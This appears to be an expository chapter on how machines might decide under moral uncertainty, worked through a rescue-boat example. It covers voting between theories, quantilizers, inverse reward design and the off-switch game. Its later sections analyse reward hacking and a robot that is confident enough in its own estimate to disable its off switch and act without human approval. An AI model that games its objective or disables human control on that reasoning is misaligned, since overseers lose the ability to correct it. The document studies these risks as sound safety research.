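Prohibitions are awkward to program. The killing view gives the passenger's death a weight of 20, so enough rescues can outweigh it. A programmer who thinks nothing should outweigh it could use an enormous weight, rank the rule against killing above all others, or bar any action whose probability of killing exceeds a limit. With a weight of 20, the killing view favours the slow route. If the rule against killing comes first and forbids any risk, the boat has to wait, because even the slow route has a 0.01 chance of an accident. If the limit is 0.05, the boat may take the slow route but not the fast channel.

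The programmer also has to decide whose attitude to risk the machine should have. Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send a team to one of two accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first, and has an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. Going to the second saves more people on average, 1.5, but Thoma sees nothing immoral or irrational in choosing the first to be sure of saving someone. If a regulator has to settle 100 such choices at once, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

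The designers of a widely used machine are in the regulator's position, which supports the usual practice of maximising expected value. But if a machine acts on behalf of one person, perhaps it should be as cautious as she would be. Thoma thinks the right answer may vary from case to case.

Her calculation assumes that the 100 rescues are independent, but machines with the same software may all make the same mistake. If 100 boats use 0.10 for the probability of a blocked channel and the true figure is 0.30, each boat loses about 2.5 lives on the designers' scale by taking the fast channel. Over 100 rescues, these losses add up instead of averaging out, so a large total loss is almost certain.

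### Letting theories vote

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. The simplest way to include moral uncertainty is to use expected choiceworthiness as the reward, but this requires a shared scale for the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its scale, and they tested two designs.

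In the first, Nash voting, each theory has its own sub-program with an equal budget of votes. At every step, the sub-programs spend votes for or against the available actions. The machine multiplies each sub-program's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The sub-programs train against each other, ideally until none could do better by changing its strategy alone.

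The second design, variance voting, applies the equal-variance method to a machine that makes many decisions in a row. It calculates the votes directly from the theories' scores, which leaves no room for tactics:

score of a = C₁ × (Q₁(a) − μ₁) ÷ σ₁ + C₂ × (Q₂(a) − μ₂) ÷ σ₂ + …

Here C₁ is the credence in the first theory, and Q₁(a) is the total choiceworthiness that theory assigns to action a and everything the machine is expected to do afterwards. The term μ₁ is the average of Q₁ over the available actions, and σ₁ measures how widely Q₁ typically spreads around that average across all the situations the machine encounters.

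Ecoffet and Lehman tried both designs in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can reach a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person. The utilitarian theory counts every person harmed, so doing nothing scores −X and switching scores −1. The deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm the agent causes, so doing nothing scores 0 and switching scores −1.

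With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence determined the agent's choice regardless of how many people were on the track. Each sub-program had only one decision to influence, so it spent its whole budget whether the stakes were large or small. The number of people began to affect the choice when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, because the sub-programs could then benefit from saving votes. With variance voting, the agent became more willing to switch as the number of people on the track rose, even in a single problem.

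In another test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, which scored −1 under the utilitarian theory and −4 under the deontological theory, or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people, which scored −2 and −1 respectively. Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, because it selected the option ranked highest by whichever theory had the higher credence. Variance voting diverted it when the credences were fairly close.

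Variance voting did worse when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that harmed a great many people. Both theories ranked this option last, at −300 and −10, and the agent never chose it. But adding it often changed the agent's choice from switching to doing nothing, because it increased the spread of the utilitarian scores and so reduced utilitarianism's influence on the choice between the other options. With five people on the track and the spread measured over this one situation, adding the doomsday option raises the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent switches from 0.5 to about 0.89.

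Nash voting did not have this problem. Programmers could delete an option that every theory ranks last, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend that fix to subtler cases. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting system without randomness cannot both respect every unanimous preference and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter dictates the result.

### Keeping an unlikely theory in check

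Designers who put moral theories on a shared scale and accept that stakes matter have to address fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the left-hand room. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory and 0.01 in a deontological theory that requires it to save anyone in plain danger.

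| Room | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, as the deontological theory requires, even though it gives that theory almost no credence. The deontological scores differ by 9,000 points, but any difference above 99 would have led to the same choice. Szabo and colleagues call these scores a numerical proxy for the force of an obligation, so a programmer's choice of proxy determines which room the robot enters.

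It has been proved that no set of moral theories makes a machine that maximises expected choiceworthiness immune to control by a single theory. Maximin across theories has the same weakness, since one very pessimistic theory can determine the machine's choices.

Their first remedy is a trimmed average. For each option, the machine drops the highest- and lowest-scoring theories, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. If k is 0.1, the robot drops the deontological theory and goes left. This stops theories with a combined credence of k or less from dominating the average, but not those with more. The machine also trims each option separately, so a theory can count towards one option's score but not another's.

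Their second remedy is to choose the option with the highest median score, weighted by credence. This prevents any group of theories with a combined credence below one half from dominating the choice in this way, but it lets any theory with a credence above one half determine the choice alone. Suppose the boat's designers have a credence of 0.6 in the equal-weight view and 0.4 in a view on which killing the passenger is as bad as letting 1,000 people die. The second view has no effect on the median, and the boat takes the fast channel. Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise, but they don't say how much to trim.

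### Choosing the plan with the least to regret

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed judging a choice by looking back on it from each of its possible outcomes. Suppose someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If she loses the toss she has nothing, but she can still defend her choice, because she had a good chance of something much better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has no such defence. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program with four steps:

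1. List each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities.
2. For each outcome and moral theory, check whether another option could have led to something better.
3. If so, check whether that other option was also the better choice beforehand, by the same theory. If it was, the outcome is one to regret.
4. Choose the option with the lowest probability of an outcome to regret.

They tested the program on an invented library system. Other students' borrowing records show that a certain book is useful for an exam, and the system can use them to recommend the book to a student who has started revising late. The recommendation raises her chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54. The program recommends the book if passing is all that matters. When a rule against misusing the records is added, every outcome of recommending the book gives cause for regret, so the program makes no recommendation.

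In another version, there is no such rule, but the other students have a 0.05 chance of finding out, and their finding out is five times as bad as passing is good. Recommending the book is then worth 0.54 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.29, which is just below 0.30, so the program again stays silent. If the chance of discovery were 0.047, it would recommend the book.

The method measures how often there is something to regret but ignores how much. In the boat case, the equal-weight view favours the fast channel, so the slow route always leaves something to regret. The fast channel does so only if it is blocked, because the killing view favours the slow route. The boat therefore takes the fast channel, where the probability of regret is 0.10. It would still take the fast channel if the probability of a blockage were 0.30, even though the slow route would then be much better on average.

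*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that plans whole sequences of actions. In its example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in 200 minutes. He can wait, or he can break into his neighbour Carla's house and take hers, which she may need. For every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying and Carla has a 0.1 chance. The program ranks moral theories instead of giving them credences, and a higher-ranked theory can override the regrets that arise under a lower-ranked one.

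If a theory that counts only Hal's welfare ranks equally with one that counts only Carla's, the program has Hal take the insulin, with a regret score of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raises the score to 0.237 but doesn't change the plan. If Carla's welfare ranks first, no risk to her is acceptable, so Hal has to stay at home, where he will almost certainly die. Ranking theories avoids having to compare their scales, but it allows the smallest concern of a higher-ranked theory to outweigh the largest concern of a lower-ranked one. Kolker and colleagues expect the computing time to grow exponentially and recommend the planner only for small problems.

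In all these experiments, the researchers supplied both the probabilities and the moral scores. The results can show whether a rule does what its designers intended and can expose odd behaviour, such as the effect of the doomsday option. But in a real library or burning building, a machine would have to estimate the probabilities itself and might miss an outcome, so the results can't show whether it would choose well there.

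### Concentrating on the worst cases

Banks measure some risks by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026), in *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, adapted this measure for programs that learn from past decisions. They give each case a moral score, which combines its consequences, the intention behind it and the principles it upholds or violates, and then train a neural network to reduce this total:

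total loss = prediction error + λ × moral shortfall

The shortfall depends on the share θ of cases with the lowest moral scores, and λ sets its weight. Aijaz and colleagues tested the method on 770 graduate applications and 32,582 loan applications. For the graduate applications, accuracy was 98.3 per cent without a moral term, 97.4 per cent when θ was 0.05, and 94.1 per cent when θ was 0.08. It fell to 58.2 per cent when θ was 1, although the published formula divides by 1 − θ and so is undefined there.

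These figures measure how much the moral term reduces accuracy, not whether it makes the decisions more ethical. That depends on the moral scores, which Aijaz and colleagues designed by hand. In the loan data, for instance, one part of the score for people who have defaulted before is 0.5 if their income is high and 0 if it is low. The researchers acknowledge that others might score the cases differently, and that ethicists would need to set the scores in real uses.

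The boat's designers could apply the same idea by comparing the worst 5 per cent of trips on each route. With equal credence in the two views, a trip that kills the passenger is worth −10.5. The fast channel is blocked on 10 per cent of trips, so its worst 5 per cent average −10.5. The slow route's worst 5 per cent consist of the 1 per cent with an accident and another 4 per cent that go normally:

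(0.01 × (−10.5) + 0.04 × 3) ÷ 0.05 = 0.3

The slow route is therefore slightly better than waiting, which is worth 0. But if the designers look at the worst 4 per cent instead, the slow route's average falls to about −0.4 and the boat waits.

### Adjusting credences to the situation

A credence taken from a survey does not reflect how well a machine can apply a theory in a particular emergency. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that a machine should rely less on consequentialism when it cannot predict the results of its actions well. They move the firefighting robot to a hospital in a country under blockade. An unconscious patient is in the right-hand room, and the left-hand room holds insulin that could save many lives if the blockade continues. The robot has little time or computing power to forecast how long the blockade will last.

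The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the left-hand room, Szabo and Modgil rate the reliability of the utilitarian score at 0.1 and the deontological score at 1. Multiplying each credence by the reliability of that theory's score gives 0.06 and 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling to add up to 1. A second method takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. For the right-hand room, where both scores are reliable, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

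Using different credences for different options has a strange consequence. In another version of the case, the robot is unsure between two forms of utilitarianism:

| Theory | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot chooses the right-hand room even though both moral theories favour the left-hand one by one point. Szabo and Modgil prove that a machine that maximises expected choiceworthiness can go against both theories in this way with either of their adjustments. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it is not necessarily a fault.

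It looks like a fault here, since the right-hand room wins only because its score gives more weight to the theory with larger numbers for both rooms. A more basic objection to the proposal is that uncertainty about how long a blockade will last is no evidence that its effects don't matter morally. That uncertainty belongs in the probabilities, where it affects every theory that takes account of risk. In the boat case, doubt about the channel affects the killing view more than the equal-weight view, because each percentage point added to b lowers the fast channel's score by 0.25 on the killing view and by 0.06 on the equal-weight view.

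The proposal is more plausible if "credence" in a moral theory means how far to trust it as a decision procedure in the circumstances. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) treat moral theories this way, as efficient strategies for agents with limited time and computing power. For such agents, a simple rule may do better than a rushed forecast of consequences. But Szabo and Modgil point out that rules can be unreliable too. A rule against vehicles in a park should not stop an ambulance, and a robot that must prevent all injury might interrupt emergency throat surgery.

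### Limiting the probability of harm

A chance constraint sets a limit on the probability of a stated harm and lets the machine choose freely among the actions that stay within it:

P(harm given A) ≤ limit

This is a natural way to program a prohibition without keeping the boat at the dock, but the limit needs its own justification. Kolker and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that if the designers raise the limit whenever the benefits are large enough, the rule turns into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

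Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a further problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. An absolutist theory permits shooting him if he means to kill them but absolutely forbids it if he is innocent. Since nobody can be sure of his intentions, the theory has to allow the shot when the probability that he is innocent is low enough.

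Suppose there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening a different group of ten. Say the limit is 0.10 and each skier has a 0.08 chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot is permissible on its own. But the probability that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 0.15, so the theory forbids shooting both, even though doing so consists only of two shots that it permits individually.

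Replanning can cause a similar problem for robots. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, describe a robot that may follow any path with a collision probability of up to 0.3. It chooses a path on which nearly all the risk comes from the first obstacle. After passing that obstacle safely, it switches to a new path that again has a risk of 0.3. Each path is within the limit when the robot chooses it, but the overall probability of a collision is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

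Axelrod and colleagues solve this by requiring that the risk the robot has already taken, plus the risk of its remaining path, stay within the limit whatever the robot observes on the way. In their example, the robot would have reached the limit at the first obstacle and could not switch to the riskier path. They also give a fast way to check that a path complies, though the guarantee depends on their statistical model of where the obstacles are.

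Adding up risks works for one journey with a clear end but gives odd results over a boat's working life. If the limit is 0.05 and each trip on the slow route has a 0.01 chance of killing the passenger, the boat can make five trips. It then must not make a sixth, even though it is no more dangerous and five more people are in the water. The designers could restart the count each day, but they would have to justify choosing that period.

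Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately. Shooting the second skier doesn't make the first more likely to be innocent, so the first has no additional complaint. The boat could then keep running as long as it carried different passengers, though the risks to any one passenger would still add up over several trips. This view fits the idea that a prohibition on killing protects individuals. But a service that carried 1,000 different passengers would kill about ten of them on average without exceeding the limit for any of them.

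Giving killing a finite weight avoids the inconsistency, because the expected harm from two independent risks is the sum of the expected harms from each. The designers would then have to accept that enough rescues can justify any risk to the passenger, which the prohibition was meant to rule out.

### Asking a language model

A designer could ask a language model what the boat should do and how confident it is in its answer, instead of writing down theories and credences. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. Researchers can check this for questions about history or chemistry, but disputed moral questions have no agreed answers, so there they can only compare the model's confidence with how much people agree.

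Researchers can test whether a language model's moral answers are stable. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 language models more than 1,300 moral scenarios. Most of the models chose the common-sense action in clear cases and expressed uncertainty in ambiguous ones. But some were unsure even in clear cases, because their answers changed with the wording of the question.

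Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a more systematic problem in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse when the question was phrased the opposite way. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Both studies relied on answers to hypothetical questions, which may not match what a model does when it controls a machine.

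A model with these biases would be a poor source of credences for the boat. It might output "no" when asked whether to take the fast channel and again when asked whether to take the slow route, which would leave the boat at the dock.

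## Limiting optimisation and asking a human

A machine that scores actions using averages, medians or votes still looks for the action with the highest score. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find an action whose score is wrong. Designers can make the machine search less hard, or make it treat its objective or its model of the world as uncertain. They can also have it check with a person before it acts.

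### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those human pilots take on similar rescues. It ranks the actions by expected value and picks one at random from the best fraction f, favouring actions that pilots take more often. If f is 1, it imitates the pilots, and as f approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that pilots sometimes take.

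Let D(a) be the probability of action a under ordinary behaviour, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of f, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by f to make them add up to 1, and gives every other action a probability of 0. No action can become more than 1/f times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ f

Now let h(a) be any harm that the score leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the actions gives:

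expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1 ÷ f) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

If the pilots' behaviour has an expected harm of 0.001 and f is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. The designers don't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may choose the most harmful action every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

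The quantilizer's expected harm reaches the limit only if all the harm comes from high-scoring actions. If harm is unrelated to the score, the expected harm is 0.001, the same as the pilots'. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A method that made some action more than 1/f times as likely would exceed the limit if all the harm came from that action. The best a method can do within the limit is to make the highest-scoring actions exactly 1/f times as likely, as a quantilizer does.

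To choose f, the designers have to weigh a better score against more possible harm. Suppose the scores of the pilots' actions are spread evenly between 0 and 5, and harm is measured in the same units. The top fraction f of actions then has an average score of 5 − 2.5f.

| f | Average score | Most harm possible | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2.50 | 0.001 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.75 | 0.01 | 4.74 |
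| 0.02 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 4.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.98 | 0.10 | 4.88 |
| 0.001 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The guarantee is best when f is 0.02. Most of the improvement over the pilots comes from fairly mild selection, and selecting much harder than this adds almost nothing to the score.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee is useless if ordinary actions are too dangerous. If pilots cause a serious accident on 2 per cent of trips and f is 0.01, the upper limit on the probability of an accident is 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Logs of human pilots are an obvious source, but logs from calm weather don't establish what is safe in a storm.

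Ordinary actions may also have large hidden benefits that offset their hidden harms. Suppose half of the pilots' actions have distant effects worth +100 and half have distant effects worth −100. The average is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless, but a quantilizer may select only from the bad half. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the guarantees available under different limits on hidden effects. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if hidden effects can make an action much worse than its score but not much better. If they can make it much better but only slightly worse, either full optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If there is no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

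Quantilizing is also weaker when choices are repeated, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges. Suppose a boat makes ten steering choices on each trip and quantilizes each one separately with f at 0.1. If the harm from each choice simply adds up, the total is at most ten times the pilots'. But the harm may come from a particular sequence, such as ten turns that are safe individually but together build up a dangerous wave. The probability of that sequence can rise tenfold at each step, or ten billion times in all, so a sequence that pilots would almost never produce could become certain.

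The boat could instead quantilize whole trips, which restores the limit of ten. The designers would then need a trusted distribution of whole trips, and the boat would have to rank far more possibilities. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions in a world with finitely many states, and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally slower than ordinary optimisation. But it assumes that the hidden penalty adds up from step to step, so it does not cover the wave.

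### Tests of weaker optimisation

Carey compared quantilizers with a maximiser and an imitator in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed objective. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned so far that it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three tasks, but their results against the imitator were much worse than the theory would suggest. They clearly beat the imitator only in the hopping robot task, with f at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers only approximated the method because they had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand recordings.

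The online essay *When to use quantilization* lists conditions a real task would have to meet for quantilization to be suitable. A modest improvement on human performance must be enough, people must convey everything important through either the objective or their demonstrations, and the machine must not make rare, unseen benefits rarer. The essay leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

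Language models allow larger tests. In best-of-n sampling, the method Aouad and colleagues used, the language model generates n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with f at 0.01.

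*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a system generates n answers and uses scores to choose one, the true quality of the chosen answer either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If quality rises and then falls, developers can look for the n at which it peaks. They can also soften the selection by choosing among the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. In one test with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, the researchers deliberately made the scores wrong for the top 5 per cent. Once n reached about 50, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true reward than always choosing the highest-scoring answer.

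The tuning requires a sample of true scores. That requirement is reasonable for summaries or stories, which people can judge after the fact. The tuning is much less useful for a rescue boat, because its designers can't find out how fast is too fast by making the boat faster until people drown.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the reward score of answers that look unfamiliar, as measured by a network's prediction error. This reduced reward hacking in best-of-n sampling on reasoning tasks, and the researchers expect, but have not tested, similar results for safety tasks. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining several reward models can reduce reward hacking, but that the problem persists when the models make the same errors.

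### Treating the objective as evidence

A quantilizer takes its objective as given and limits how hard it pursues it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the objective that designers write down as evidence about the one they intended. Designers usually choose an objective because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The machine therefore considers many possible intended objectives, and asks how likely the designers would have been to write this one if each were correct:

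P(stated objective given intended objective) ∝ exp(β × intended value of the behaviour that the stated objective produces in the design setting)

A high β means that the designers are good at choosing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each intended objective.

Suppose the boat comes across an orange shape floating in its path, unlike anything on the test courses. The stated objective gives driving over it a value of 0, but intended objectives that give it a value of −6 or +6 would have led to the same behaviour on the test courses. The tests therefore can't distinguish between these objectives, and the boat should be unsure about the shape in a way it isn't about swimmers or fuel.

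Uncertainty alone doesn't change the boat's route. If −6 and +6 are equally likely, their average is 0, and a boat that maximises expected value drives straight over the shape. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled plausible objectives and had their robot plan for the worst one, which makes the boat go around the shape.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested planning for the worst plausible objective in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's training map had only dirt, grass and a target, and the test map also had lava, which the stated objective did not penalise. Robots that planned for the worst plausible objective entered the lava less often than robots that took the objective literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrain types,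 because it could label lava as the target.

This caution also makes the robot avoid good things it has never seen, such as a pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also requires an arbitrary choice of zero point for each objective, which affects the result. If staying at the start always counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. Using the average behaviour from training as the zero point worked best in these tests, probably because the two maps were similar.

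*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the inference also needs both a prior that includes something close to the intended objective and a practical way to update that prior. If none of the boat's candidate objectives accounts for wakes, inference won't make it slow down near swimmers.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Inverse reward design deals with doubt about what the designers want. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to doubt about how the world works. Their agent gives each model of the world a probability and updates it with experience. It then takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, β, and applies maximin to them. (This β is unrelated to the one in inverse reward design.)

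Suppose the boat gives a probability of 0.6 to a model in which b, the chance of a blocked channel, is 0.05, 0.3 to one in which b is 0.15, and 0.1 to one in which b is 0.60. If β is 0.5, only the first model counts and the boat takes the fast channel, which scores 4.225. If β is 0.8, the second model counts too. The fast channel's lowest score is then 2.675, so the boat takes the slow route, which scores 2.865. If b is in fact 0.05, the boat scores 1.36 less than it would have in the fast channel, a bigger loss than one life on the designers' scale.

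The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. It does this when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's pessimistic plan, or when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event, for instance the boat's wake rupturing the sunken tanker. Among the agent's models is one that agrees with the true model until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever. Experience can't count against this disaster model any more than against the true one, because the two make the same predictions until then. If β is high enough for the disaster model to count, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks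 another plan or leaves the decision to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event on its own is limited by:

P(agent causes the event first) ≤ (1 − β) ÷ initial probability of the disaster model

This protects against dangers that the designers never described, which no penalty in the objective can do. But if the disaster model starts with a probability of one in a million, the designers must set 1 − β to one in a hundred million to lower the limit to 1 per cent. An agent that pessimistic has to consider an enormous number of models. The same reasoning applies to good and harmless events, so the agent will also avoid being the first to try a better route.

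The proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers. The agent also requires far too much computation to run except with very simple models, so it serves better as a standard for practical methods to approximate. Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### What the caution costs

The three methods lose performance in different situations. In the earlier example, a quantilizer with f at 0.02 gives up only 0.05 of the best ordinary score, but it can never choose something that no pilot would do. Inverse reward design loses little performance in familiar settings and a lot in new ones, where the machine avoids treasure as well as lava. Pessimism loses the most when the agent has little evidence, and in theory the loss shrinks as the agent learns.

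*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that weakening an agent's optimisation is an inefficient safeguard because it restricts all of the agent's planning, including the harmless parts. It prefers limiting how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning. Developers then reward the agent only for near-term results and for a person's approval of each step. The agent doesn't learn elaborate schemes whose benefits come later, because later results never affect its training. In a cited study by Farquhar and colleagues, this prevented language-model agents from gaming tasks over several steps. The drawback is that the approver has to judge which steps will turn out well.

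*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to accept some loss of performance. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and does little damage, while an extremely capable one pursuing an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world. The paper states conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces something valuable.

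The theorem assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are much worse than the present, and it is unclear how close any real system is to the dangerous level of capability. Still, it gives reason to doubt that designers can always fix a bad objective by adding a few more terms. But finding the right limit on capability is the same problem as finding the peak in best-of-n sampling, and designers can't find it by raising capability until a catastrophe happens.

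### Letting a human decide

Suppose a machine is considering an action worth +5 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The action's expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so the machine on its own should do nothing, which is worth 0. Now suppose the machine can propose the action to a person who knows which value the action has. She allows it if it is worth +5 and stops it if it is worth −10, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3.

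If she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, asking is worth:

0.6 × 5 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 3 − 7e

The value of asking also falls by d, the loss from delay. If the human's error rate, e, is 0.1 and d is 0.5, asking is worth 1.8. Without delay, asking is better than doing nothing as long as the human errs less than three times in seven.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this structure to study whether a robot would let people switch it off. The robot can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to press the switch. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot has a reason to keep the switch because the person's decision,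 unlike a shutdown caused by lightning, is evidence about whether the action is good.

The model makes strong assumptions. The robot has the same goal as the person and only lacks information about it. She understands the proposed action and decides on that basis. There is only one decision, and her response is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about her goals in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

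The game also includes only one person. On the rescue boat, the passenger might press the switch whenever the boat turned towards the fast channel, but the two swimmers the boat can save only by taking that channel would never press it. The designers still have to decide whose answer counts, as they do with a survey of moral views.

### When the machine is too sure

The main criticism of the game is that a robot loses its reason to defer as it becomes confident. Suppose it now gives the action a 0.99 probability of being worth +5 and a 0.01 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 10 = 4.85, while asking is worth 4.95 − 5.05e. Asking a human who never errs adds only 0.10, and if she errs more than about 2 per cent of the time, the robot does better, by its own estimate, to act without her.

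Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive to defer = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(override)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value. The last term is the size of the robot's estimate multiplied by the chance that she will overrule it. As σ shrinks to zero, the first term does too, so the robot gains nothing by deferring to someone who might be wrong.

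If the robot's confidence is justified, this may be the right result. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler turn it off. But a robot with a bad model can be just as confident. If the true probability is 0.6 and the person errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot acts and loses 1 on average, when asking would have been worth 2.65. This is when people most need the off switch, but they may be unable to tell from outside whether the robot's confidence is justified.

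Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers have to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence supports gives it more reason to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off between a robot so certain that it may override an irrational person and one so uncertain that it asks too often to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

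These replies explain what the designers need to achieve, but they don't protect anyone if the designers fail. A robot with a mistaken model calculates its uncertainty from that model. A safer design would also put the switch where the software can't reach it, and require approval for certain actions no matter how high they score. The designers would then need to justify the list of actions, much as they need to justify the limit in a chance constraint.

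### How much an answer is worth

The value of asking a human is the expected value of choosing after the answer, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. The same calculation applies to any other way of getting information. For someone who maximises expected value with a single set of beliefs, free information never has negative value, and it has positive value only if it could change the choice.

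Suppose the boat can send a drone to check whether the channel is clear. With b at 0.10, the boat would take the channel if it is clear, which is worth 5, and the slow route if it is blocked, which is worth 2.865:

0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × 2.865 ≈ 4.79

The fast channel scores 3.45 without the check, so the drone's report is worth about 1.34. If each minute of delay loses 0.3 lives, the boat should wait for the report if it will take up to four minutes, but leave at once if it will take five.

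The designers can also calculate the value of settling their moral disagreement. If they learned that the equal-weight view was true, they would choose the fast channel at 4.40, and if they learned that the killing view was true, they would choose the slow route at 2.77. The average is 3.585, so the answer would be worth 0.135. Knowing whether the channel is clear is worth about ten times as much.

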